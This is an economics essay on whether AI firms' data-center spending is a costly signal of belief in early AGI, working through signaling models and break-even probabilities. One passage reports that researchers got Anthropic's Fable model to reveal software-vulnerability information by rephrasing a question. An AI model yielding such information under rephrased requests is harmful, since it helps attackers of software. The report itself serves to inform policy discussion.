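# Costly Signals and AI Investment: Testing Whether Spending Shows Belief in Early AGI

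## What a costly signal is, and why AI spending is read as one

In economics, a costly signal is an action that reveals something about whoever takes it, because it would be a bad choice for anyone else. Some people argue that AI companies' spending is a costly signal of what their leaders believe about the future of the technology, whereas the leaders' public forecasts are only words. The belief concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A person with short timelines thinks AGI will probably arrive within a few years. Most of the spending is capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here chips, data centers and the power to run them.

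Several AI executives have publicly stated short timelines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted in January 2026 that within one to two years AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields. A company that sells AI and needs investors to fund its development benefits from such a forecast whether or not its leaders believe it, so many people prefer to look at spending. *The biggest bet in history*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, dismisses public statements and concludes from the budgets of the hyperscalers (the companies that build data centers on the largest scale: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) that they "really believe in AGI soon". Pueyo, in *When Will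 We Make God?*, argues that hyperscalers would not invest so much if they expected to wait 10, 20 or 30 years. Pueyo uses a more demanding definition of AGI, an AI better than nearly any human at nearly all tasks that people can do on a computer.

Public forecasts and investment plans can also conflict. In 2025 the investor Cahn observed in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that prominent figures were pushing back their predicted dates for AGI while companies proposed investments that, in Cahn's judgment, only AGI could justify. Someone who wants to know what these companies expect then has to decide whether to trust the forecasts or the investment plans.

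Sarma and colleagues treat the idea more cautiously in their RAND review, under the heading "The Market Weight Signal". They write that investment by the big technology firms "constitutes an implicit forecast" of when AGI will come, whereas people in surveys and prediction markets give their forecasts directly. The review puts yearly AI infrastructure spending by firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. Cyc, a knowledge base that was the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues see this gap as "skin in the game" that separates the present period from earlier waves of enthusiasm. Their spending figure dates from February 2025, and the companies soon exceeded it. Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, reported that capital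 expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet came to about $410 billion in 2025 and could pass $700 billion in 2026.

They add three cautions. The firms that invest the most often also make the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm those forecasts. A firm may also spend because it could not survive a competitor reaching AGI first, even if its leaders have not concluded that AGI is near. And a few hyperscalers hold much of the capital and see few equally attractive uses for it, so the scale of the spending may be due as much to market structure as to belief in early AGI.

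The points about competition and market structure both describe a company that spends heavily without expecting AGI soon. If these companies are common, heavy spending is weak evidence that a company expects AGI soon, and dollar totals don't show how common such companies are. Economists have had a precise way to state this kind of problem since the early 1970s.

### The job-market model

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, begins with an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Asking does not help, since every applicant would claim to be productive. A low-productivity worker produces 1 for the employer, and a high-productivity worker produces 2. Before applying, a worker can acquire any level y of schooling. This costs a low-productivity worker y and a high-productivity worker y/2, including time and effort as well as fees. To isolate the effect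 of the signal, the model assumes that schooling does not change how much a worker produces.

Suppose the employer believes that workers with a schooling level of at least y\* produce 2 and all others produce 1, and sets wages equal to those amounts. Each worker will then choose either no schooling or exactly y\*. Schooling between zero and y\* adds cost without raising the wage above 1, and schooling beyond y\* adds cost without raising it above 2.

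A low-productivity worker keeps 1 without schooling and 2 − y\* with it, so the worker skips school if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1.

A high-productivity worker keeps 1 without schooling and 2 − y\*/2 with it. The worker goes to school if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, or y\* < 2.

Both conditions hold for any required level between 1 and 2. In that range, the employer can infer a worker's productivity from the diploma, even though the schooling did not raise that productivity. Three values of y\* show what goes wrong outside the range.

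| Required level y\* | Low-productivity worker's net pay with schooling | High-productivity worker's net pay with schooling | Net pay without schooling | Who goes to school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | High-productivity only |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Neither |

If the employer sets the requirement at 0.8, low-productivity workers also earn diplomas, and the employer pays them 2 before learning from their output that its belief was wrong. If it sets the requirement at 2.5, it finds highly productive people among the unschooled. If it sets the requirement at 1.5, each round of hiring confirms its belief, so the employer has no reason to change the wage offer and the workers have no reason to change their choices. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming and treats a set of them, with the behavior they produce, as an equilibrium.

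Now suppose schooling costs both kinds of worker the same amount, y. Low-productivity workers still stay away only if y\* > 1, but high-productivity workers now go only if 2 − y\* > 1, which means y\* < 1. No value of y\* satisfies both conditions. Raising the price of schooling for everyone does not help, because it deters both kinds of worker equally.

Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the general formula. Let the two kinds of worker produce f₁ and f₂, with f₂ the larger, and let a unit of schooling cost them c₁ and c₂, with c₂ the smaller. The required level must then satisfy

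(f₂ − f₁)/c₁ < y\* < (f₂ − f₁)/c₂.

With outputs of 1 and 2 and unit costs of 1 and ½, this gives the range from 1 to 2 again. If the high-productivity worker's unit cost were 0.9 instead of ½, the range would shrink to between 1 and about 1.11, and if the costs were equal, there would be no range. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Spence shared, describes it as a basic insight that signaling succeeds only if its cost differs *sufficiently* among the senders. Signaling can fail even when the difference is large, if the available signals come in the wrong sizes. In Spence's own illustration, a school sells education only in lumps of one unit or three. One unit is too little to keep low-productivity workers out, and three are too many to be worthwhile for high-productivity workers, so nobody can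 signal.

A total of $700 billion in AI spending shows how expensive the investment is, but that alone isn't enough to infer what companies believe. For that, we need to know how much more the investment would cost, net of returns, for a company with long AGI timelines than for one with short timelines.

### Separating and pooling

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), a survey of the game theory that grew out of this work, calls the informed party the sender and the party who draws the inference the receiver. The private fact about the sender is its *type*, which is the worker's productivity in the job market and, in the argument about AI, the probability that the people who set a company's budget assign to early AGI. In a *separating* equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver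 learns nothing new.

Pooling can occur even when the signal is costly. Suppose half of all workers have low productivity, so the average worker produces 1.5. The employer takes a missing diploma as proof of low productivity and pays 1, but treats a diploma as no evidence either way and pays 1.5. If the diploma requires schooling of y\* = 0.4, a low-productivity worker who gets it keeps 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and a high-productivity worker keeps 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Both amounts are more than 1, so everyone goes to school. The employer never sees evidence against its beliefs, and diplomas don't distinguish one type of worker from the other. In general, this outcome is stable if y\* is below 1 − q, where q is the share of low-productivity workers. Spence points out that it remains stable even if schooling costs everyone the same. A technology company would be in a similar position if investors marked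 down any firm that failed to build data centers, since it would build them regardless of what its leaders thought about AGI.

Workers can also pool, with everyone choosing no schooling. Suppose the employer pays the average wage of 1.5 to anyone without a diploma and 2 to anyone who has reached schooling level 1.5. A high-productivity worker who went to school would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is less than the 1.5 available without a diploma, so nobody goes. The costs and the required level are the same as in the middle row of the table, where schooling sorted workers perfectly. Only the employer's belief about people without a diploma has changed. Unequal costs therefore make separation possible but don't guarantee it.

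These equilibria persist because the employer hires repeatedly and learns afterwards how productive people were. Observers of AI companies cannot yet look back on a series of earlier AGI investments, check which boards had short timelines, and correct their reading of the next one. To infer beliefs from AI spending, they therefore have to work out what each type of company would gain from it.

The model's assumption that schooling teaches nothing also leaves out a case that is important for data centers. Suppose schooling of level 1.5 added 2 to the output of anyone who took it. A low-productivity worker would then produce 3 and keep 1.5 after paying for the schooling, compared with 1 without it. That worker would enroll even if the employer already knew their productivity. Spence allows for education to be productive, but notes that if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone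 invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, a data center that earns its cost back from ordinary cloud customers can be worth building even if it signals nothing.

The general condition behind separation is *single crossing*, which requires that if one type of sender would accept a higher level of the signal in exchange for better treatment, every higher type would strictly gain from the same exchange. The name comes from a graph with the level of the signal on one axis and the reward on the other, where each type has a curve through the combinations it finds equally good. The curves of any two types cross only once, because the higher type always needs less extra reward for each unit of signal.

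The used-car warranty, the main example in Kreps and Sobel, is closer to an investment than schooling is, because the terms are the same for every seller and only the expected cost differs. Suppose, for illustration, that a three-month warranty adds $600 to the price of a car. The owner of a sound car expects repairs of $50 a month, or $150 in all, and comes out $450 ahead. The owner of a bad car expects repairs of $300 a month, or $900 in all, and would lose $300. Only the sound car's owner would offer this warranty, so it separates the two. A one-month warranty that added the same $600 would not separate them, because the bad car's owner would expect to pay only $300 and would offer it too.

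Chips, likewise, cost about the same for a company with short timelines as for one with long timelines, but the two expect different returns. AI investment therefore satisfies single crossing easily, because any asset worth more if AGI arrives early will appeal more to a company that expects it early. The requirement that a company with long timelines turn the investment down is harder to meet. Even a clean result has limited precision, since companies assign many different probabilities to early AGI. Kreps and Sobel show that under single crossing, the types that send the same signal form an unbroken range. If only fairly confident companies would make an investment, then making it shows that a company's confidence is above some cutoff, but not how far above.

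### When words are enough

The claim about AI spending also holds that forecasts are cheap talk and therefore worthless as evidence. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A better-informed sender sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects both their payoffs. In the strict sense of the term, those payoffs depend only on the truth and the receiver's action, not on the message itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, adds that the available messages do not depend on the truth, which distinguishes cheap talk from evidence the receiver can check. An executive who privately expects AGI in 2045 can say "2028" as easily as one who expects it in 2028.

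Such messages can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an applicant, Sally, whose ability is either high or low, and an employer, Rayco, with one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill. Rayco wants to match the job to her ability. In one version, Sally wants the same thing. With high ability she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, while with low ability she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She tells the truth and Rayco can believe her, because lying would get her the job that is worse for her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and gives her 2 whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

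An observer has more reason to believe an executive who tells the company's own planners when to expect AGI than one who tells investors, even though the words may be identical and cost nothing both times. The executive wants the planners to order the right amount of equipment, and so is like the Sally who wants the right job. When raising money from investors, the same executive is closer to the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless.

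Sobel and Crawford analyzed the cases in between, where interests partly conflict, and found that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. For example, suppose an executive's private probability of early AGI could be anything from 0 to 1, and investors at first consider every value equally likely. Investors want an accurate estimate, the executive wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high, and both mind an error in proportion to its square. The executive can't credibly report an exact figure, because investors would subtract 0.1 and the executive would add another 0.1 to make up for it. But the executive can credibly say "unlikely" for figures below 0.3 and "likely" for figures above it. Investors who hear "unlikely" estimate 0.15, the middle of that interval, and those who hear "likely" estimate 0.65. An executive whose true figure is 0.2 wants investors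 to believe 0.3. Saying "unlikely" puts their estimate 0.15 below that target, while saying "likely" puts it 0.35 above, so honesty is the better choice. If the executive wanted to inflate the estimate by 0.25 or more, even these two statements would not be credible.

There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender may as well babble, though Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two parties share a language and an interest in using it. But the abstract of Spence's Nobel lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2001), describes the alignment of incentives in markets as typically imperfect. On this view, AI leaders' forecasts are weak evidence, and they convey "soon" or "not soon" better than a specific year.

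A free message can be informative if the sender and receiver have aligned interests. Observers may learn nothing from an expensive action if every type of sender would take it. People sometimes stretch the term "cheap talk" to cover any action that believers and non-believers in early AGI would find equally worthwhile. A ten-billion-dollar data center could be cheap talk in this loose sense, but not in the strict sense, which covers only free messages.

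### Deliberate signals and revealed beliefs

Signaling theory can apply to data centers even though most companies do not build them to make a point about AGI, because a signal does not have to be intended. Spence remarks that a person who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling" and simply invests if the return is sufficient. Kreps and Sobel even include the antlers of deer, which only a strong animal can grow large, and note that the biologist Alan Grafen's formal model of such displays is virtually identical to the job-market model. The test is whether the action would be a bad choice for another type, and it applies equally to a data center built for profit and to a gesture meant to persuade.

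AI spending can be read as a "signal" in two ways. It can be a *deliberate signal*, meant partly to change what investors, recruits, rivals or governments think of the company. It can also be a *revealed belief*, where the company buys what it expects to pay off and an observer infers the expectations that would make the purchase sensible. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, and it works even if the company isn't trying to influence anyone.

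The job-market model is an extreme case of signaling to an audience, because the whole reward for schooling comes from what the employer infers from it. A data center earns most of its money from customers who pay for computing and do not care what the builder thinks about AGI. Revealed belief is therefore usually the better description of spending on data centers, and any approval from investors is an extra return. Spence allows for the reverse case, in which the signal's reward is the main return, by noting that any benefits of education besides the wage should be added to the wage.

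Publicity matters differently depending on whether spending is read as a deliberate signal or as a revealed belief. A deliberate signal works only if people see it. If an observer is trying to infer belief, publicity is if anything a complication, because a company with long timelines might announce a giant project to raise its share price. That explanation doesn't apply to a quiet investment. The amount spent also means something different under each reading. In the job-market model, raising the required level of schooling uses up more resources without sorting workers any better, so a company trying to impress may spend well beyond what its beliefs about AGI would justify as plain business.

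Some of what looks like a signal may also reflect fixed traits. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can change, from *indices* such as age, which a person can't. A company chooses how much to spend on data centers, but its existing cash and cloud business are closer to indices in the short term. If the richest companies spend the most, part of the pattern comes from their wealth. This is the same problem as RAND's caution about market structure. It suggests comparing a company's AI spending with what that company could otherwise do with the money, rather than with the spending of poorer firms.

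In the 1981 survey, Spence shows why spending data alone cannot establish what a company believes about AGI. Schooling is a pure signal in one model, makes workers productive in another, and rations a limited number of good jobs in a third. In all three, people with more schooling earn more, and people with lower schooling costs get more of it. To tell the models apart, one would have to know what workers would have produced with levels of schooling they did not choose. The equivalent for AI is what a company with long timelines would have spent with the same cash, customers and rivals. Nobody can observe that company, so anyone trying to infer belief from a data center has to estimate what the data center would have been worth to it.

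## Working out which beliefs would justify an investment

How much an investment would have been worth to a company that doubts early AGI depends on what else that company believes. Some doubters expect a great deal from ordinary AI products, such as coding assistants and customer-service software, and others expect very little. Three imaginary companies cover the main cases. The *AGI believer* gives a 50% probability to early AGI, meaning AGI within four years. The *product optimist* gives it 5% but expects large profits from ordinary AI products. The *skeptic* gives it 1% and expects little from ordinary products either.

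Product optimists would build many of the same data centers as AGI believers, to sell ordinary computing and AI services. People who infer belief in early AGI from spending usually compare believers with skeptics, who have no reason to build if AGI is far off. Pueyo's claim that hyperscalers would not invest so much if they expected to wait decades for AGI is therefore convincing about skeptics but fails for product optimists.

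Leaving out the product optimist can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose there are ten companies: two AGI believers, six product optimists and two skeptics. All except the skeptics build a data center. An observer who thinks every company is either a believer or a skeptic will conclude that all eight builders are believers. Only two of them are, so learning that a company has built a data center raises the chance that it is a believer from 20% to just 25%.

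The product optimist is hard to rule out because the observer can see neither the probability the company assigns to early AGI nor its expectations for ordinary products. In the textbook chapter *Signalling*, Rasmusen (2005) uses a company issuing new stock to show that a sender with two hidden traits needs two signals to reveal them. A data center is a single signal, and strong expectations of either kind could explain it. An observer who wants to isolate belief in AGI has to look for an investment that would not be worth making for the profits from ordinary AI alone.

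The opposite mistake is to dismiss a signal because everyone sends it. Rasmusen imagines an employer who finds that every applicant has researched the company before the interview. The research seems to reveal nothing, but the need to do it may have discouraged less serious candidates from applying. Similarly, if every leading AI developer spends heavily, the spending may reveal little about belief, or people who doubted AGI may never have founded or joined such a company.

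### The break-even probability

Let I be the cost of an investment, V_A its value to the company if AGI comes early, and V_N its value if AGI comes late or never. Let B be the value of any side benefits the company receives either way, such as good publicity. All four are present values, so money due later counts for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, for example, $439 million due in four years has a present value of $300 million.

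If the company gives early AGI a probability of p, the investment is worth making when its expected value at least covers its cost:

p·V_A + (1 − p)·V_N + B ≥ I

Multiplying out the second term and collecting everything that contains p on the left gives

p·(V_A − V_N) ≥ I − B − V_N.

Dividing by V_A − V_N then gives the lowest probability at which the company should invest, called the break-even probability, or p\*:

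p ≥ p\* = (I − B − V_N) / (V_A − V_N)

The numerator is the loss if AGI comes late. The denominator is how much more the investment is worth if AGI comes early.

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on equipment that will be worth $300 million if AGI comes early and $20 million if it comes late, with no side benefits. The $20 million is low because the equipment has few ordinary uses, and all three companies agree on these figures. Then

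p\* = (100 − 0 − 20) / (300 − 20) = 80/280 ≈ 29%.

| Company | Probability of early AGI | Expected value ($ million) | Expected gain or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI believer | 50% | 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 20 = 160 | +60 |
| Product optimist | 5% | 0.05 × 300 + 0.95 × 20 = 34 | −66 |
| Skeptic | 1% | 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 20 = 22.8 | −77.2 |

Only the AGI believer invests, so the investment separates it from the other two companies. For this to happen, p\* has to meet two requirements:

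non-believer's probability < p\* ≤ believer's probability

The product optimist would also invest if p\* were 5% or less, and even the AGI believer would decline if p\* were above 50%. An observer should use the product optimist as the non-believer, because the other doubter is less likely to invest.

The diploma in Spence's model works as a signal under the same two conditions, because it must deter low-productivity workers but not high-productivity ones. Rasmusen adds that separation is possible even if the signal costs the high type nothing, as long as it costs the low type something. The AGI believer in the example expects to gain $60 million, so it isn't making a sacrifice either. The investment is a costly signal because the product optimist would expect to lose $66 million by making it.

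The formula treats a dollar gained and a dollar lost as equally important, but a company that fears bankruptcy would want a probability well above p\*. If companies disagree about the values, each has its own p\*. For an ordinary data center, the product optimist's p\* could easily be below 5% because that company expects a high V_N. The inequality reverses if V_A is smaller than V_N. Suppose an asset costs $100 million and would be worth $120 million if AGI came late but only $60 million if it came early. A company would buy it only if it put the chance of early AGI at one-third or less, so the purchase would be evidence that the company doubts AGI will come early.

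### How the size of the prize changes the answer

The result depends heavily on V_A, the value of the equipment after early AGI. The table below varies V_A while keeping the cost at $100 million and V_N at $20 million.

| V_A ($ million) | p\* | AGI believer's expected gain or loss | Product optimist's expected gain or loss | Who invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62% | −15 | −73.5 | Neither |
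| 180 | 50% | 0 | −72 | AGI believer, just breaking even |
| 300 | 29% | +60 | −66 | AGI believer |
| 1,000 | 8% | +410 | −31 | AGI believer |
| 2,000 | 4% | +910 | +19 | Both |

The investment separates the two companies when V_A is at least $180 million and less than $1,620 million. At $1,620 million or more, even a 5% chance of winning the prize justifies investing. Rasmusen finds the same effect in a version of the job-market model where a diploma costs low-ability workers 4 and they earn 2 without it. If high-ability workers produce 5.5, a diploma raises pay to 5.5 at most, so a low-ability worker who got one would keep no more than 1.5. If high-ability workers produce 12, employers will pay 7 for a diploma even if everyone has one. A low-ability worker then keeps 3 with the diploma, so both kinds of worker get one and it no longer separates them.

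The more AGI would be worth to its owner, the lower the probability needed to justify spending heavily on it. A company could think AGI within four years is very unlikely and still find the investment attractive. This is a problem for anyone who argues both that AGI would be worth a vast fortune to its owner and that heavy spending proves a company expects it soon.

Even when the investment separates the two companies, it may not show that the investor expects early AGI. With a p\* of 29%, a company that put the chance of early AGI at 35% would invest even though it thought AGI would probably not arrive in time. To infer a probability of at least 50% from this investment, an observer would need to know that the company expected the equipment to be worth no more than $180 million to it after early AGI.

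### What early AGI would be worth to its owner

An observer can often find the cost of an investment in a contract or a set of accounts. V_A is much harder to estimate because it is the company's own forecast about an economy that nobody has seen. It includes only what the company itself would receive, so it could be small even if AGI were enormously valuable to the world.

One reason is that a rival may get there first. In *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced that the company would drop its limit on investors' profits, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the limit had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI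 to improve AI.

Suppose the $300 million in the base example is an average. The company thinks it has an even chance of being the leader when AGI arrives, and its equipment will be worth $600 million if it leads and nothing if it doesn't. Assuming a total loss is harsh for some assets, because a company with spare data centers could rent them to the winner, and an investor can own part of a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic, with up to $25 billion more committed, and that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Losing the race would therefore hurt a model developer much more than a company that rents out data centers or a shareholder in several developers.

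The state might also take control of a company that had built AGI, or was about to. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains how the government could do this cheaply. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, but the shares that control Anthropic carry no right to its profits. The government might therefore gain control by seizing only those shares, for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to go public. Porcaro calls the approach fairly novel, expects shareholders to sue, and thinks it may be unlikely to happen soon. Anthropic's prospectus includes possible nationalization among its political risks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

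A government can reduce V_A without taking over anything. Fortune, citing media reports, describes how Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Fable model to give out information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. An export control followed. The article suggests that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. The most capable systems are the most likely to provoke such orders, so this risk may grow as AI approaches AGI.

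Suppose the company in the example expects that, in a quarter of the cases where it leads, the government will take control and pay $200 million for equipment that would otherwise be worth $600 million. V_A falls from $300 million to 0.5 × (0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 200) = $250 million, and p\* rises from 29% to 35%, but the AGI believer still invests.

Competition could reduce returns even more. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that consumers received nearly all of the benefit from new technology between 1948 and 2001. NBER's summary of the research, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the share that went to the businesses introducing the technology at about 2.2%. At that rate, a technology worth $10 trillion to society would bring its developers a total of $220 billion. According to the summary, Nordhaus also calculated how much company values should have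 risen in the technology boom of the late 1990s if entrepreneurs could have kept 90% of the gains from faster productivity growth. The result was about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Investors had apparently priced in a far larger share of the gains than innovators had ever kept on average.

That average covers the whole non-farm business sector over half a century, and a small group of AGI developers might keep much more. Their share would depend partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the profits of leading AI providers depend on how easily others can compete with them. With no competition, the providers keep a fixed share of the value that AI adds. If open-weight models turn advanced AI into a commodity, those profits disappear even if no government taxes them.

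If competition reduces the leader's $600 million to $360 million in the running example, while the compensation for a government takeover stays at $200 million, V_A becomes 0.5 × (0.75 × 360 + 0.25 × 200) = $160 million, and p\* rises to 57%. The AGI believer now declines to invest because it would expect to lose $10 million. An observer would be wrong to take this decision as a sign of long timelines, since the believer still assigns early AGI a 50% probability.

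Some believers also think AGI could be a disaster. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Amodei's range isn't specifically about early AGI, but if it applied there and the equipment were worthless after such a catastrophe, V_A would fall again, from $160 million to between $120 million and $144 million. The break-even probability would then be 65% to 80%.

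The timing of revenue growth within the four years also matters. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in February 2026 that buying $1 trillion of computing a year would bankrupt Anthropic if its revenue growth came just a year late.

### Whether money would matter more or less

So far the calculation has assumed that a dollar is as useful after AGI as before it. OpenAI has warned investors in its for-profit arm that this may be wrong, and that they should think of their investment as something like a donation. If AGI made most goods almost free, or if governments redistributed wealth, a large share of a successful company might bring its owner little extra benefit. A believer who expected this would have less reason to invest for profit and more reason to spend the money now.

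Others argue that money would matter more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models transformative AI, defined as AI that irreversibly changes most important aspects of life. In the model, AI takes over all human labor, and each household's share of the new AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. A household with twice the wealth of another gets twice the AI labor in the baseline case and four times as much in a more competitive case. Households therefore try to build up wealth before the AI arrives, even through investments with poor ordinary returns, but nobody gets ahead because they all do the same.

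If Maresca is right, a company that expects early AGI might value an asset partly for the position it would give the company when AGI arrives, which would raise V_A. But the same race for wealth would also raise one-year interest rates, to between 10% and 16% in the baseline case, compared with about 3% without the competition. If rates stayed constant for four years, $439 million due at the end would be worth $390 million today at 3%, but only $242 million at 16%. Maresca also assumes, without trying to show it, that wealth would determine who controls AI labor.

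Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives another reason to value money after AGI: many people might be poorer. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface and had AI agents generate the rest. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI increases total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so that investor's consumption falls by 25%. At the model's assumed level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is then about 3.2 times as valuable to the investor as before. AI stocks do well in this situation, so people buy them as insurance. A 1% chance of such an advance in each period is enough to roughly double the price of AI stocks relative to their dividends, compared with other stocks. The risk of human extinction reduces this effect, because investors who don't survive can't use the money.

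High AI share prices are therefore compatible with a low probability of AGI. If a company's managers valued money as these shareholders do, the $300 million in the base example would count as about $950 million, and p\* would fall from 29% to about 9%. A company that gave early AGI a 10% chance would then invest.

### Whose belief the investment reveals

The people who make a company's decisions may disagree. Suppose the founder gives early AGI 50%, the board 30% and the finance chief 20%, and they are considering the base investment, which has a p\* of 29%. If the founder can decide alone, the company invests, but the decision is no evidence of what the other two believe. If a majority of the three is enough, the company also invests, because the board's 30% is above p\*. If all three have to agree, the finance chief blocks the investment. An investment made under this last rule would be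 the strongest evidence, since it would show that even the most doubtful of them was at or above 29%.

Voting rules at technology companies often give one person or group far more power than their financial stake would suggest. Porcaro notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes. If a founder with the same holdings gave early AGI a 50% chance and every other shareholder gave it 5%, the average belief weighted by ownership would be about 11%, well below the break-even probability of 29%. The founder could still choose directors who would approve the investment, so it would reflect one person's opinion rather than the market's forecast.

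A nonprofit foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's stock, according to Porcaro, but it can appoint every director of the for-profit company and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's description of its structure. Anthropic separates control from profit even further. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock offering, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. The board must balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly.

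These arrangements make V_A harder to estimate. A founder may care about being the one who builds AGI, or about preventing someone less careful from building it. A trustee may approve an investment for its expected effect on safety. For either of them, early AGI could make the investment worth far more than the money it returned, and p\* would then be lower than a calculation in dollars suggests. Either might also decline a profitable investment because they thought it dangerous.

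Investors have their own V_A, which depends on the terms of their contracts. Under OpenAI's original design, investors' returns were capped and the nonprofit owned everything above the cap, according to the company's announcement of OpenAI LP. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so even an investor who was certain of AGI could expect only a small part of what it would be worth. Microsoft, another investor, can commercialize OpenAI's AGI only through 2032, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the page for a podcast episode on the company's 2025 restructuring. That right could be worth a great deal if AGI arrived in 2028, but would be worth nothing if it arrived in 2033.

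## Subtracting what the investment earns if AGI comes late

In the base example, the $100 million of equipment was worth only $20 million if AGI came late, because it had few ordinary uses, whereas most data centers have many. The table below keeps the cost at $100 million and the value after early AGI at $300 million, and raises V_N, the value if AGI comes late. All three companies still agree on the figures, which are in millions of dollars.

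| V_N | Loss if AGI comes late | p\* | AGI believer's expected gain or loss | Product optimist's expected gain or loss | Skeptic's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 29% | +60 | −66 | −77.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.8% | +95 | +0.5 | −7.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | +100 | +10 | +2 |

The cost is the same in every row. When V_N is $90 million, the product optimist invests too, although it gives early AGI only a 5% chance. When V_N is $100 million, even the skeptic invests.

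Rewriting the break-even formula shows which part of the cost matters. Let L be the loss if AGI comes late, which is I − B − V_N, and let G be the gain if AGI comes early, which is V_A + B − I. Together they add up to V_A − V_N, so

p\* = L / (L + G).

In the middle row, this is 10 / (10 + 200), or 4.8%. If a company expects to get its money back even when AGI comes late, L is zero or negative, and we can't infer anything about the company's timelines from the investment, however large.

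V_N usually falls as a company builds more. Suppose a company builds five data centers for $100 million each, and each would be worth $300 million after early AGI. If AGI comes late, the first is worth $130 million because it serves the best customers, and the next four are worth $110 million, $90 million, $60 million and $20 million. The product optimist would build the first three, so only the last two, with break-even probabilities of 17% and 29%, distinguish the AGI believer from the product optimist. An observer who treated all five as a single $500 million purchase would calculate a p\* of about 8% and underestimate how strongly a company must believe in early AGI to build the fifth.

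### Why people call an expensive investment cheap talk

At $100 million each, these data centers are too costly to be cheap talk in the strict sense. In the loose sense, spending is cheap talk if believers and non-believers would both gain from it, even by very different amounts. With a V_N of $100 million, the AGI believer expects to gain 50 times as much as the skeptic, but both build the same data center, so an observer can't tell them apart. The size of the budget therefore doesn't refute the claim that the spending is cheap talk in the loose sense.

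### The handicap principle and its correction

Biologists have argued for decades about whether a signal has to be wasteful to be honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that features such as the peacock's tail are honest signs of quality because they are a burden. Zahavi wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly", and later argued that the waste itself keeps them honest. The idea was controversial until 1990, when Grafen published the model that closely resembles Spence's and said it vindicated Zahavi.

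*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that Grafen misread the result. In the model, a larger display harms a weak male more than a strong one, and each male grows the size that suits his condition. This difference between males keeps the display honest, and no male grows a larger display than is worthwhile. Zahavi had suggested a mechanism like this in 1977 but never gave up his original principle.

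According to Penn and Számadó, later theoretical work showed that the costs honest signalers actually incur are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. In one model they describe, two animals signal their strength at no cost before a fight. A weak animal that pretends to be strong risks having to fight a strong one, and this risk can be enough to keep it honest.

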